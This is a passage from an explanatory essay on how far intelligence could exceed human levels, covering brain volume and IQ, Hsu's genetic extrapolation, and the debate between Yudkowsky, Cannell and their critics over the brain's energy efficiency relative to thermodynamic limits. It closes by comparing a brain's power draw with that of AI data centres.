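| Pietschnig and colleagues, healthy samples with the best tests | 3,364 | 0.31 | 9.6% | 4.7 |
| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | 0.19 | 3.6% | 2.9 |
| *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* | 18,426 | 0.276 | 7.6% | 4.1 |

Among people of the same sex, an extra 120 cm³ of brain volume, roughly one standard deviation, predicts 3 to 5 more IQ points. The link with education is even weaker. An extra 100 cm³ predicts less than five additional months of schooling, according to Medical Xpress (2018).

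These numbers make it very unlikely that von Neumann owed his ability to a large brain. Hsu guesses that he was six standard deviations above average, or 90 IQ points. At 3.6 points per standard deviation of volume, he would have needed a brain 25 standard deviations larger than average, or about 3,000 cm³ larger, to gain those points from brain volume alone. At the same rate, doubling an average brain of 1,350 cm³ would add only about 40 points, though the correlation can't be trusted that far outside the normal range.

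The correlation also doesn't prove that volume improves reasoning. Men have noticeably larger brains than women on average but score about the same, so other features of the brain must be able to make up for differences in volume. Genetic evidence gives some support to a causal link. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* used inherited variants that affect head size in infancy as a natural experiment, since children receive them largely at random from their parents. The variants for larger heads were associated with better test scores, but they could improve scores in other ways, for example by changing how neurons connect.

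Differences in brain volume explain less than 10% of the variation in intelligence test scores. Some of the rest is measurement error, and much of it comes from differences in genes, health and schooling. Scores can also change a great deal without a comparable change in the brain's size or energy supply. Over about a century, raw scores in some countries rose by the equivalent of 30 IQ points, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Flynn thought people had become better at abstract and hypothetical problems rather than more intelligent in every respect. If he was right, schooling and culture can greatly improve some kinds of reasoning without the brain using more power.

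### Do higher scorers use less energy?

In 1988 the psychologist Richard Haier and his colleagues tested the link between energy and intelligence. They used PET to measure glucose use in the brains of eight volunteers taking Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Higher scorers used less glucose, with correlations of −0.44 to −0.84 depending on the brain region. Haier proposed that more intelligent people solve a problem with fewer neurons or circuits, an idea called the neural efficiency hypothesis.

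Practice seemed to have a similar effect. In 1992 his team scanned eight people who were new to the video game Tetris, then scanned them again after several weeks of practice. Their scores had risen about sevenfold, but their brains used less glucose while they played.

Eight people are too few to show how strong such a link is. If a study of that size finds a correlation of −0.7, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to −0.94. Later results were mixed. In 1995 a team that included Haier adjusted the difficulty of a memory task to each person's ability, and this time the higher scorers used more glucose. In a 2009 review, Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink found that the original pattern held best for easy and moderately difficult tasks, and mainly in the frontal lobes. On very hard problems, more able people often show greater brain activity, perhaps because less able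 people have given up.

The original result may therefore mainly show that a given test is easier for people who are good at it, just as a fit runner has a lower heart rate at a given pace. The possible saving is also small, since even someone who used no extra energy on a demanding task would save less than a watt. Haier's studies do support the more modest point that people who reason better don't need noticeably more power to do it.

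### Combining the best genes

Genetics offers a way to estimate how far human ability could rise without a new kind of brain. IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.77, those of ordinary siblings raised together at 0.47, and those of unrelated children adopted into the same family at only 0.05. Similarity in scores therefore rises roughly in line with the share of genes people share, at least among people who grew up in reasonably good conditions. Thousands of genetic variants each raise or lower ability slightly, and no single gene has a large effect.

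Hsu, a physicist, reasons from this that some possible combinations of existing variants would produce people far more intelligent than anyone yet born:

1. About 10,000 variants affect cognitive ability, and their small effects add up.
2. Chance determines how many favourable ones each person inherits. The standard deviation of that number is about √10,000 = 100.
3. Someone six standard deviations above average, such as von Neumann, has about 600 more favourable variants than the average person.
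4. Someone with nearly all the favourable variants would be about 100 standard deviations above average.

That would be 1,500 IQ points above average, although Hsu usually speaks more loosely of IQs of around 1,000. Chance has never come close to producing such a person, because there are vastly more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. Hsu can therefore hold both that existing people may be running into genetic limits, as he suggests in another article for Nautilus, and that far greater ability is possible.

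Plant and animal breeding shows that selection can push a trait well outside its original range. After more than 100 generations of selection for high or low oil content, two strains of maize differed by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day.

*Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) objects that nobody knows what an IQ of 1,000 would mean. Hsu largely concedes this, and says only that such a person would far exceed everyone who has ever lived. The figure of 100 standard deviations has a more serious problem, which is that it ignores how common the variants are. In an example from the same paper, the average person carries 1,000 unfavourable variants at 10,000 possible sites, with a standard deviation of about 32. Nobody can lose more than all 1,000 of them, so the largest possible gain is

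1,000 ÷ 32 ≈ 31 standard deviations.

Even this figure includes only genetic variation. If genes account for half of the variation in test scores, it corresponds to about 22 standard deviations of actual scores, or 330 IQ points. That is still far beyond any known person, but less than a quarter of the original figure.

Both calculations assume that the effects of the variants keep adding up. In the same example, someone three standard deviations above average carries about 900 unfavourable variants and someone three below carries about 1,100, so almost everyone falls between those numbers. The effects seem to add up within that range, but the most favourable combination has none of these variants, and a relationship that is nearly linear between 900 and 1,100 variants could level off long before zero. Hsu himself points out that genes could interact strongly without this showing up in comparisons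 between people. Most of the variants are rare, so any particular pair seldom occurs in the same person.

The same reasoning gives an impossible result for height. Hsu estimates that height also depends on about 10,000 variants. A standard deviation of height is about 7 cm, so 100 of them would make a person 7 m taller than average. Human legs couldn't support someone almost 9 m tall, because body weight rises with the cube of height and bone strength only with the square. A brain would also meet physical limits, such as those on wiring and heat, though no one knows how far above the present IQ range they would begin to matter. Breeders run into similar problems well before any theoretical maximum. Modern meat chickens, for example, grow so fast that many have leg and heart problems.

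Researchers are a long way from being able to test the extrapolation, because they can't yet identify most of the variants. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues published predictors based on genetic data from about 1.1 million people. These explained 7 to 10% of the variation in cognitive test performance. A predictor that explains 10% has a typical error of

15 × √0.9 ≈ 14 IQ points,

which is hardly better than guessing 100 for everyone. Nautilus carried Hsu's forecast that predictions would eventually be accurate to within 10 points, which requires explaining about 56% of the variation. He estimated that this would take roughly a million people with both DNA and test scores. Lee's team had education records for that many, but cognitive scores for only about a quarter of them. Their predictors also work less well for comparing siblings, since some of what they pick up is the family environment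 that tends to accompany certain genes.

### Why evolution did not supply more intelligence

If greater intelligence were useful and easy to produce, natural selection should already have produced it. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They apply it to any proposed improvement to the human body or mind, and give three kinds of answer that would make an improvement plausible.

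The tradeoffs may have changed. Plentiful food and modern medicine have made the extra calories, harder childbirth and longer childhood that come with a larger brain easier to bear. The benefits have changed too. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) point out that our ancestors needed to watch for predators, but many people now need to concentrate on text or numbers for hours. Giving up some sense of smell or awareness of one's surroundings for better abstract reasoning might have been a net disadvantage on the savannah but an advantage in an office.

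This explanation works well for brain size but less well for mental effort. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that people might think better with more mental energy, though they would burn more calories. But they would need very few extra calories, so past food shortages don't explain well why people don't already have that energy.

Selection favours traits that leave more surviving descendants, but people also value many things that don't. Contraception is the clearest example, because it gives people control over their lives while reducing the number of children they have. Mathematical talent may be another. A gift for number theory would have done little to help a hunter-gatherer raise a family, so we have no reason to expect that selection pushed it anywhere near its maximum.

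Finally, there are some improvements evolution cannot make. It could not have added silicon chips to the brain, however useful they would have been. It can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse. People might be better off without an appendix, but a slightly smaller one seems more likely to become infected, so selection can't remove it gradually.

Evolution is also slow. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation that improves fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% to 50% of a population. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, most of the time our species has existed. This would help explain the thousands of slightly harmful variants in Hsu's model, because selection removes each one very slowly while new mutations keep appearing.

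These answers weaken the efficiency argument's inference that long selection has made the brain close to the best possible. Human brains may be well adapted to the lives of hunter-gatherers and still be far from the best reasoners that neurons could make. But the answers only explain how more intelligence could be possible even though evolution didn't produce it. They don't show how much more. Some apparent room for improvement may also come with hidden drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes childhood diarrhoea less common. A variant that raises test scores could similarly do harm elsewhere.

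### The first species to build a civilisation

Another evolutionary argument is that humans are close to the least intelligent species that could build a civilisation. Human technology depends on cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last, and this presumably requires some minimum level of intelligence. Culture changes far faster than genes do, so the first species to reach that level would fill the world with farms and cities before it had time to evolve much further. Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and one of Cannell's readers used it against him.

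This argument is a good reason not to assume that humans are at the top of the scale just because no other animal is above them. But, as Cannell replied, it gives very little evidence of where the top is. The biological limit could be slightly above the level that civilisation requires, or far above it.

We also can't be sure that humans had only just reached the threshold when civilisation began. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and farming began within the last 12,000 years or so. If our ancestors were intelligent enough to farm long before that, farming must also have required something else, such as a stable climate or larger populations. In that case, we can't infer from the start of civilisation when they crossed the threshold, or how far beyond it they were.

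Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, are a useful test of whether a large brain is enough. Their braincases averaged roughly 1,400 to 1,550 ml, depending on the sample, which is at least as large as those of people today. They used fire, made glue from birch bark and hunted large animals, but never developed anything like farming or cities.

One possible explanation is that Neanderthal brains were organised differently from ours. Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Robin Dunbar argued in 2013 that Neanderthals had larger eyes and bodies and so needed more brain tissue for vision and movement, which left less for other things. Other researchers have questioned whether the size of an eye socket reliably indicates the size of the visual cortex. Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered groups, where useful inventions could easily be lost when their inventors died. We can't test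 their reasoning, so we don't know whether they were less intelligent than *Homo sapiens* or just less fortunate. Either way, a brain of our size or larger was not enough to produce a civilisation.

The apparent shrinkage of human brains since the last ice age is a second test. If the average braincase fell from the 1,499 ml of the Upper Palaeolithic skulls to about 1,350 ml, the modern correlation between volume and scores would predict a loss of 4 or 5 IQ points. Yet nearly all growth in human technology happened over the same period. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that the decline was real and began about 3,000 years ago, and suggested that people in complex societies could rely more on knowledge held by the group. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data the following year and found no such decline. They noted that a large share of the skulls came from the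 last century and few came from the period when the decline supposedly began.

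## How close the brain is to the physical limits of computing

Energy limits how much a brain can compute, though it doesn't determine how well a person reasons. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and writers who disagree about human intelligence have compared the brain with this minimum. Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy, while Jacob Cannell thinks the brain is within about a factor of ten of what conventional hardware could achieve.

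### The Landauer limit

A bit is a single choice between two values, such as 0 and 1. Erasing a bit means resetting it to 0 whatever it held before, so that the memory no longer contains the old value. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasure must release a minimum amount of heat. The usual modern version of his argument depends on entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in:

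1. The entropy of a system with W equally likely arrangements is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
2. A memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 has twice as many possible arrangements as a cell that certainly holds 0. Erasing the bit therefore lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
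4. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q ÷ T.
5. The heat released is therefore at least kT ln 2.

*Deconfusing Landauer's Principle* criticizes short versions of this argument for leaving the meaning of "entropy" unclear. In step 2, entropy reflects uncertainty about which value the cell holds. If a cell always holds 0, resetting it need not release any heat. Erasure has to release heat because the same procedure must turn both a 0 and a 1 into a 0.

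The heat released by erasing a bit is so small that nobody measured it for half a century. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reported the first measurement. Physicists used a laser to create two neighbouring wells, representing 0 and 1, and tracked a tiny bead as it moved between them. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the heat came to Landauer's value.

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the limit is

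1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit.

The 20 W that people usually assume in this debate would therefore pay for

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

The better supported figure of 15 W would pay for 5 × 10²¹.

The usual unit of brain computation is the synaptic operation, the effect of one incoming spike at one synapse. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and each receives about one spike a second, it performs that many synaptic operations a second. Each operation then has enough energy available for very roughly 7 million to 70 million erasures. In their audit of the cortex, Levy and Calvert found a similar gap, a factor of about a hundred million, for the computation in a single neuron.

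This ten-million-fold ratio doesn't measure how much energy the brain wastes. A synaptic operation may do the work of many bit erasures, in which case it shouldn't be compared with just one. The ratio also divides the brain's whole power by the number of synaptic operations, although some of that power replaces proteins and keeps cells alive, which would be necessary even if signals used no energy.

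The limit is also unrealistic for a working device. Erasure reaches kT ln 2 only if it happens extremely slowly and the designer can use any physical process. A brain can't meet either condition, because it has to react within a fraction of a second and grow from living cells. Physicists have since derived thermodynamic speed limits, which give the extra energy a process must use to finish in a fixed time.

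Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and some computations can be done without erasing any. Their theoretical minimum energy is zero, so any real computer is infinitely inefficient by that standard.

### Yudkowsky's half a million

Yudkowsky made his claim in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay about attempts to predict when AI will match humans. In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he estimates that the brain uses roughly 500,000 times as much energy to compute as thermodynamics requires at body temperature. He contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP. That enzyme may be close to 100% efficient, but all of metabolism depends on it and evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine it, whereas complicated brains are much more recent.

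Yudkowsky's physical reason is the work of the ion pumps. After a spike, they have to move thousands of ions across every small section of the axon and the dendrites (the branches that receive signals) before the neuron can fire again. In 2023 he raised the same objection with Cannell in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which announced a contest to test Cannell's claims. About 10,000 messenger molecules carry a spike across a synapse, and the cell then has to collect them again. None of these steps is thermodynamically reversible. He couldn't see how such a process could get even within a factor of 1,000 of the limit.

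In Lennie's energy figures for the human cortex, the receiving side of the synapses uses about 1.25 billion ATP molecules per spike. Some 8,750 synapses respond to each spike, so each uses roughly 140,000 ATP. In a cell, one ATP molecule supplies about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ J, enough to erase about 28 bits at the Landauer limit. Each responding synapse therefore uses enough energy to erase about 4 million bits, not counting the energy used by the axon that delivered the spike.

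Whether this is wasteful depends on how many bit erasures a synaptic operation needs. Each operation has 7 million to 70 million available, and dividing that by Yudkowsky's figure of half a million gives 14 to 140. His figure therefore makes sense if an operation needs that many erasures. Cannell thinks it needs the equivalent of far more.

### Cannell's calculation

Cannell compares a synapse with a connection in an artificial neural network, the type of program behind most modern AI. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects another. When a signal arrives, a computer must read the weight from memory, multiply the signal by it and add the result to a running total. While the network is learning, it must also update the weight. Cannell argues that a synapse does the equivalent of all these steps in one tiny device.

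*Brain Efficiency* estimates the minimum energy for this in electronvolts. One electronvolt (eV) is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, and the Landauer limit at room temperature is a little under 0.02 eV.

1. A device keeps a bit stable with an energy barrier between its two states, and random heat can push the bit over the barrier. The chance of an error falls exponentially as the barrier rises. A bit energy of 0.02 eV gives an error almost half the time, and 0.1 eV gives one about 1% of the time. Cannell uses about 1 eV for reliable bits, roughly 50 times the Landauer limit.
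2. He treats a wire or axon as a row of tiles about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) long. Passing a bit from each tile to the next uses up one bit energy, so sending a reliable bit along a millimetre of wire takes about 10⁻¹³ J.
3. His figures imply that the brain contains about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites. At an average of 10 bits a second, this wiring needs at least 1 W for reliable signals, or 0.1 W if the brain can tolerate more errors.
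4. A synapse multiplies in analogue form, which means that it represents a quantity by an amount of electric charge. Random variation blurs that amount, so precise multiplication requires many charged particles. Cannell estimates that 8-bit precision, enough to distinguish 256 levels, requires about 100,000.
5. At 0.1 eV each, 100,000 particles need 10,000 eV, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ J. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, this comes to 0.16 to 1.6 W.

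Step 4 follows from the statistics of random counts. A signal that averages N particles typically varies by about √N, so distinguishing 256 levels takes about 256², or 65,536, particles. Cannell's more detailed calculation gives about 100,000.

Adding 1 W for reliable wiring gives a minimum of 1.2 to 2.6 W. The 10 W that Cannell assumes the brain uses is four to nine times this minimum, and 15 W is six to thirteen times. He concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires and so could use less energy, so he puts the brain within a few orders of magnitude of the limit regardless of size.

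The 100,000 particles in Cannell's calculation match estimates of how many ions cross the receiving membrane when a synapse responds. Yudkowsky sees these ions as redundant copies of one simple signal, but if Cannell is right, the synapse needs them for precision. Yudkowsky replied that listing what a synapse does doesn't explain why it has to move so many molecules.

Cannell's answer depends heavily on the figure of 8 bits, because each bit removed cuts the number of particles needed by a factor of four. *Brain Efficiency* itself cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at about 5 bits. By the √N rule, 5 bits need only 1,024 particles. If every synapse worked at that precision, their combined minimum power would fall from 0.16–1.6 W to less than 0.03 W.

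Cannell says that many synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but that the most precise ones account for most of the energy. He also argues that learning requires more precision than using what was learned, because a synapse has to add up many small, noisy corrections. This is true of artificial networks. His estimate still requires enough high-precision synapses to raise the average, and he bases the 8-bit figure partly on what works in computers.

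He also offers an indirect check. In 2021, a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI, did about as much computation as he estimates the brain does, but used 300 W instead of 10 W. He put such chips within a factor of 10 to 100 of their limit, so the brain, which uses a thirtieth of the power, must also be close. The check isn't independent of the main calculation, because both use the same estimate of what a synapse does.

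### The 2023 reply

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes three steps in Cannell's calculation.

The first is the energy of a reliable bit. DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but denies that the device has to turn all of that energy into heat. The device could recover most of it and reuse it, as an electric car recovers some energy when it brakes. Only kT ln 2 has to escape as heat.

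DaemonicSigil's second objection is that nothing in physics requires analogue multiplication. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally and then discarding both erases at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.32 eV. Cannell's analogue method needs thousands of electronvolts. Even if random variation in the signals helps the brain, the objection still holds, because a device can gain energy by absorbing randomness from its surroundings.

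The third concerns wires. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and a machine could in principle recover the energy that set it moving. Cannell had accepted that light and superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) can send signals this way, but considered both impractical inside a chip. DaemonicSigil replied that this is an engineering limit, which future inventors may overcome.

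The choice of minimum changes the result enormously. At 20 W and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ J per operation:

| Assumed minimum for a synaptic operation | Energy | Brain's energy use compared with this minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ J | 7 million to 70 million times |
| Digital 8-bit multiplication, as DaemonicSigil calculates it | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 400,000 to 4 million times |
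| Analogue 8-bit multiplication, as Cannell calculates it, without wiring | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 12 to 125 times |

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls within the range for digital multiplication, so he and Cannell can reach very different answers even if they agree on how much energy the brain uses.

Cannell replied that he had meant the limit for conventional hardware, which discards the energy of each bit as heat. All brains and commercial computers work this way. He also objected that DaemonicSigil had left out the design and wiring of a practical multiplier. This is a fair criticism of the 0.32 eV figure, because the many switches in a conventional digital multiplier discard bits throughout the calculation as well as at the end.

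One reader objected that "near the thermodynamic limit" sounds far stronger than "near the limit unless someone makes reversible computing work". Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". *Brain Efficiency* includes this restriction in places, but *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* omits it when using thermodynamics to accuse Yudkowsky of a basic error. The omission matters because Yudkowsky may have been comparing the brain with anything that physics permits.

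Cannell had some reason to read Yudkowsky more narrowly. Yudkowsky blamed the gap on ion pumping and on how recently brains evolved, which suggests he thought biology had made poor use of the materials it had. A comparison with superconducting wires would be weak evidence on that point, since evolution could not have used them.

### How the prize contest ended

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced the contest in April 2023. He said he was impressed by Cannell's analysis but couldn't judge it himself. He said he would reward serious work on the technical claims without deciding who was right. The contest attracted more than 100 detailed comments. In July he named four winners, who received $150 each: Steven Byrnes, Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil and a commenter called spxtr. All four had criticised Cannell's physics.

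Byrnes, a physicist by training, argued against the tile model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. In a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises everywhere at almost the same moment. Bits don't move from tile to tile, overwriting an old value at each step, so Landauer's argument doesn't apply to each nanometre of wire.

He explained the losses in real chips by a mismatch in voltage. An ordinary transistor, the switch in a computer chip, needs about 500 millivolts to work reliably, but 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a readable signal along a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about

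(500 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 500,000

times more than they need to. Tiny voltage converters or a different kind of switch could close the gap in principle. Byrnes knows of laboratory demonstrations for some of these ideas, but doesn't expect commercial chips to use them soon.

Byrnes's formula predicts losses close to those in Cannell's model and in actual chips. Cannell had taken the match between his model and real chips as support for the model, but since a different explanation gives similar results, the match is much weaker evidence than he thought. Erdil and spxtr found a more direct counterexample when they calculated that losses in an ordinary coaxial cable are below the minimum the tile model allows. Cannell later said he regretted calling his wire estimate "fundamental" and that he had meant a practical trade-off between energy, size and speed.

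These objections apply less clearly to axons. A neuron has to pump sodium out along the whole length of the axon after each spike, so longer axons do use more energy, as Cannell says, but a thinking machine doesn't have to use axons.

DaemonicSigil's winning entry reexamined the energy needed for a reliable bit. A bit needs its high energy barrier only while its value must be kept. The entry simulated a device that gradually lowers the barrier, lets the bit settle and then resets it. The device erased the bit with an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ using about 0.81 kT, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.69 kT. The simpler procedure in Landauer's original paper used about 20 kT in the same simulation.

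Cannell answered that raising and lowering the barrier must use energy that the simulation ignored. Michael Frank, an expert on reversible computing whose work both sides had cited, then joined the discussion and confirmed that more complicated procedures can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, but they take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy the controls need. DaemonicSigil was therefore right that physics permits reliable erasure using little energy in principle, though a simulation can't show that anyone could build a device that saves energy overall.

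Gietelink Oldenziel had given a talk on Cannell's ideas before the contest. By the end he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still valued what Cannell had written about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers. He said this was a layman's view. The contest did not produce an agreed figure for the brain's efficiency.

### Reversible computing

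The efficiency limit for machines depends partly on whether anyone can build useful computers that avoid erasing information. The basic steps of most computers erase it. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so nobody can recover the original pair from it. When all pairs are equally likely, the gate loses about 1.2 bits per operation on average.

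A reversible gate is one whose inputs can be worked out from its outputs. For example, one such gate takes two bits, a and b, leaves a unchanged, and flips b if a is 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. Circuits built from reversible gates, including some that act on three bits, can carry out any computation.

A reversible computer has to keep its intermediate results, which would soon fill its memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that the computer could undo these results instead of erasing them. It finishes the calculation, copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the calculation backwards until the intermediate results are gone. This takes about twice as many steps and needs more memory during the calculation.

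The summary of Cannell's views in the contest announcement lists two further problems. A conventional computer removes small errors at every step by discarding them as heat. In a reversible computer they build up until the machine corrects them, which requires erasing information. Reversible computers are also more sensitive to noise. They save the most energy when they run slowly, so doing the same work in the same time may take many more parts.

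In 2023 Cannell described the field of reversible computing as roughly one researcher, Frank, and some graduate students, and it has grown a little since. Frank joined Vaire Computing, a start-up trying to commercialize reversible chips, and has estimated that the approach could eventually make computing up to 4,000 times more energy-efficient. Vaire reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy in its circuits. That is still far from a processor that does useful work on less energy than a conventional one, so it was reasonable for Cannell to consider only conventional hardware in a forecast of the next few years, but that restriction is no reason to think that the brain is near the limit of what physics allows.

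### Estimating the brain's computation in FLOP/s

People often express the brain's computation in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. One such operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers, and computer makers use FLOP/s to describe how fast their machines are. In a 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain. He considered four methods:

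1. The mechanistic method estimates what it would take to imitate the brain's working parts closely enough to reproduce its abilities. Carlsmith assumes that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second and that each takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations to imitate, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the middle of a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.
2. The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and arrived at about 10¹⁴ calculations a second.
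3. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the Landauer limit to find a maximum.
4. The communication method starts from how much information the brain moves between its parts. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

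If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 W, it performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² at its usual precision for AI work, so the brain would be about 35 times more efficient. The brain would be about a third as efficient as the chip at the low end of the mechanistic range and about 3,500 times more efficient at the high end. Comparisons like this are too uncertain to show whether the brain is close to any limit.

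The limit method gives a maximum of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, if each floating-point operation in the brain requires erasing at least one bit. Carlsmith interviewed physicists about this bound, and Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation for which he wrote the report, published notes from the interviews. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel says he expects the brain to perform far less computation than the bound allows. From a physicist's perspective, most of what happens in the brain produces entropy but has nothing to do with computing. Even nerves that carry a simple command, such as to kick a leg, use much more energy than Landauer's limit requires for the few bits in the message.

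The assumption that computing must involve erasure needs qualification. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, separates two meanings of "reversible". A step is logically reversible if its output determines its input. Thermodynamic reversibility concerns the whole range of states a system might be in, and whether one could in principle recover the energy used. A device can erase a bit in a thermodynamically reversible way, and it can also waste energy on a logically reversible step. Counting logical operations therefore can't show how much energy a device loses. This distinction probably doesn't invalidate the bound as a maximum, because the brain wastes so much energy on each signal, but it does make the bound a poor estimate of how much the brain computes.

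### Does reasoning need all those operations?

A computer's FLOP/s rating measures arithmetic whose results a user can check. A machine rated at a million FLOP/s can add or multiply a million pairs of numbers every second, while a person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in a second. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain instead describes how much computing would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities. He says that none of his methods directly shows the smallest amount that would be enough. The most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's way.

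Cannell and his critics mostly argued about whether the brain uses little energy per operation, which is a separate question from whether a task needs those operations. Suppose a machine adds numbers with the least energy that physics permits, but multiplies 5,678 by 1,234 by repeatedly adding 5,678. It needs more than 1,200 additions, while long multiplication needs four short multiplications and a few additions. Nearly all of the machine's additions are unnecessary, even though each one uses as little energy as possible.

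The brain is very inefficient at arithmetic, even if its synapses are as efficient as Cannell believes. If multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes someone five minutes, the brain uses about 4,500 J in that time. Counting only the extra 0.75 W or so that mental effort adds, the multiplication still takes about 225 J. A computer chip needs about a billionth of a joule or less, so it is more than a hundred billion times as efficient at this task.

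General reasoning may resemble vision, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years, or arithmetic, which is too recent for that. One critic told Cannell that his argument that the brain uses efficient methods was strong only for vision, and that he had made no comparable argument about reasoning. Cannell agreed that this argument was "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about energy. He supports it with his record of predicting that large neural networks trained on a lot of data would succeed, and he infers that there is limited room for better methods.

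His predictions show that he understood something important about how machines learn, but not that a brain reasons with nearly the fewest operations possible. A method can work well and still use far more computing than necessary. We can calculate the minimum number of operations for some simple tasks, such as sorting a list by comparing its entries, but nobody has done so for planning a journey or finding a new proof.

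## What a machine gains from more power, speed and memory

A machine that uses energy far less efficiently than a brain can still do more computation by drawing more power. If it got a thousandth as much computation from each joule, it would match a 20 W brain at 20 kW.

Current chips are probably not far behind the brain in energy efficiency. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips it compares perform fewer than 3.5 trillion arithmetic operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach that level. The comparison is rough because a synaptic operation may do the work of more than one arithmetic operation.

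The comparison that Legg made in his interview with Google DeepMind covers four respects:

| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 W | 200 MW | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about a million |
| Signals per second on one channel | 100–200 | 10 billion | 50–100 million |
| Speed of signals | 30 m/s | 300,000 km/s | 10 million |

He concluded that machines have an advantage of six to eight orders of magnitude in all four at once. The ratios are about right, but they shouldn't be multiplied together, because some of the advantages overlap. Faster signalling, for example, uses more power.

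### Power

Legg's 200 MW is already well below the largest sites. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing equipment at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, could draw about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 came second with 946 MW. New Carlisle can therefore draw as much power as

1,037,000,000 ÷ 20 ≈ 52 million brains,

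or 69 million at the better supported 15 W. The true capacity could easily be 40% higher or lower, and a site doesn't always run at full capacity. But even at a thousandth of the brain's efficiency, New Carlisle would do as much computing as 52,000 brains.

This does not make it 52 million times as intelligent as a person, or even 52,000 times. A data centre divides its power among many separate jobs, so each user's question gets a tiny part of it. Also, 52 million people of average ability might not find a proof together that none of them could find alone.

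More computing for a single system brings diminishing returns too. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and found that each tenfold increase in the computing used for training lowered the prediction error by about 11%. If that trend held over a 52-million-fold increase, the error would fall by about 59%. Nobody knows how to convert this into a gain in reasoning, which could be much larger or smaller.

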